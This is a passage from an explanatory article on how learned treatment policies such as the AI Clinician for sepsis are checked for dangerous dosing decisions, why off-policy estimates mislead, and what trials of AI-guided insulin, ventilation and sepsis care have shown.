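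The other patient they examined had lung cancer and died. In all five simulated courses, the patient survived, although adjusting fluids and vasopressors could not have cured the cancer. The program's data didn't include the diagnosis, so a larger sample would not have corrected the prediction.

Inspecting patients also exposed a flaw in how the records ended. The AI Clinician's data stopped after 20 four-hour blocks, and its designers added each patient's eventual survival or death immediately after the last block, so patients still in intensive care at that point appeared to end their stay suddenly. The model therefore often predicted that stays would end too early, even for very ill patients. Among simulated survivors who left before the cut-off, 52.8% were still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

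The method relies on clinicians' judgement and a few striking cases, so it can reveal a fault but can't show that a policy has none. Searching for unusually aggressive treatment would also miss a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients. The search for surprisingly good predicted outcomes might find such a policy if the model predicts that those patients will survive. A hospital worried about undertreatment could also search for severely ill patients for whom the policy recommends much less treatment than doctors give.

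### Testing for known dangers

Clinicians can also define dangerous decisions in advance. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined scenarios of giving too little or too much of each drug, then compared how often the AI Clinician and the doctors made each dangerous choice. The pressures below are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

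| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

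The AI Clinician made fewer dangerous choices than doctors in three scenarios, but did not differ significantly from them in withholding fluid from patients with low arterial and central venous pressure. Across all decisions, the program made 20,079 dangerous choices, about 7% fewer than the doctors' 21,489.

This kind of test doesn't need the missing outcomes, because it checks only what the program recommends. It is also directly relevant to undertreatment. But the scenarios don't separate patients by SOFA score, so a policy could pass on average and still undertreat the most severely ill. The high rates among doctors suggest that the definitions also caught some reasonable decisions. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some of the other untreated patients may have been receiving end-of-life care.

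Festor and colleagues also retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous choice. The number of dangerous choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure. They applied the penalty to the doctors' recorded decisions, so if no doctor had ever made a dangerous choice in a particular state, the program would have no example from which to learn to avoid it there. Banning the dangerous actions directly would prevent them in those states too.

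Off-policy evaluation gave the retrained policy a value of 90, the original program 99.5 and the doctors 0. If the scale was the AI Clinician's usual one, from −100 for death to 100 for survival, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died. Neither is believable for these patients, about 22% of whom died within 90 days. The count of dangerous choices is therefore better evidence than the estimated values, although it covers only the dangers that the experts thought of.

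### What trials have tested

Very few learned treatment policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care, published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records, two used simulators and three included trials in people. The trials covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery, but not sepsis. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) attribute the shortage of trials to ethical and practical barriers, and warn that off-policy evaluation can hide a policy's poor behaviour.

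The strongest trial evidence for AI-guided dosing comes from insulin. In a randomised trial in China, either an AI system called iNCDSS or senior physicians adjusted insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The trial included 149 adults, according to JoVE. It ran on three wards and treated each patient for five days, according to EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the AI system and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0), according to Epocrates.

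This showed that the system was not much worse than senior physicians, but not that it was better. The trial was also short and took place only in Chinese hospitals (AJMC, 2025). These accounts don't establish that the system learned its doses by reinforcement learning. Insulin is an easier case than sepsis because doctors can measure glucose within hours and correct a poor dose, and few of these patients are near death.

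Among sepsis treatment policies, the AI Clinician has come closest to bedside use. Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes a plan to run it in "shadow mode" in two British hospital groups, with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a planned follow-up study that would run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The follow-up's registry entry, dated February 2023, lists an observational study of 64 patients due to finish in June 2023. The entry gives the study's status as unknown, and there appear to be no results.

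Running a program silently is a safe way to find software faults, absurd recommendations and patients unlike those in the training data. It could also show how often an uncertainty rule would make the program defer, and for which patients. But the patients receive the treatment their doctors choose, so a silent study can't show what would have happened after a treatment the doctors didn't give.

More recent sepsis work remains retrospective. *OVISS*, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients, used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. *ABC'S of AI* reports that following the policy was projected to reduce the odds of death by 19%. The E-value was only 1.46, so modest hidden confounding could explain the result. The stroke study shows that even a high E-value wouldn't have been conclusive.

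The evidence for ventilation is similar. VentPilot, a system published in October 2026, learned to recommend ventilator settings from records and doctors' preferences. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in one hospital and 3.1 more in another. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned patients to care that followed VentPilot's recommendations. Its advice may have matched doctors' decisions more often in patients who were easier to treat.

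*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check with digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients. A digital twin can include knowledge of how the lungs work that the records lack. The check is independent only if the policy didn't learn from the same model, and the model's predictions for untried ventilator settings are only as good as the physiology in it.

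Automated ventilation can be tested in randomised trials. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) describes an international trial, but its systems adjusted the ventilator in response to live measurements rather than applying a treatment policy learned from old records. Tundra Space's *AI-Guided Mechanical Ventilation in Children* lists a planned paediatric trial of AI advice, which had not begun recruiting.

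No trial appears to have tested an uncertainty rule, which withholds a learned policy's advice when the records support it poorly. Researchers could test one by giving every patient's doctor the same policy and deciding at random whether the rule applies. Comparing the policy and rule together with ordinary care would not isolate the rule's effect, because a good result could also come from the policy itself or from the doctors' corrections.

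Such a trial would be hardest to run for severe patients, who matter most here. Even if the rule raised their survival from 40% to 50%, a very large effect, a trial would need about 770 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If one sepsis patient in ten is that ill, as in the invented records, the hospitals would have to screen about 7,700 patients to find that many.
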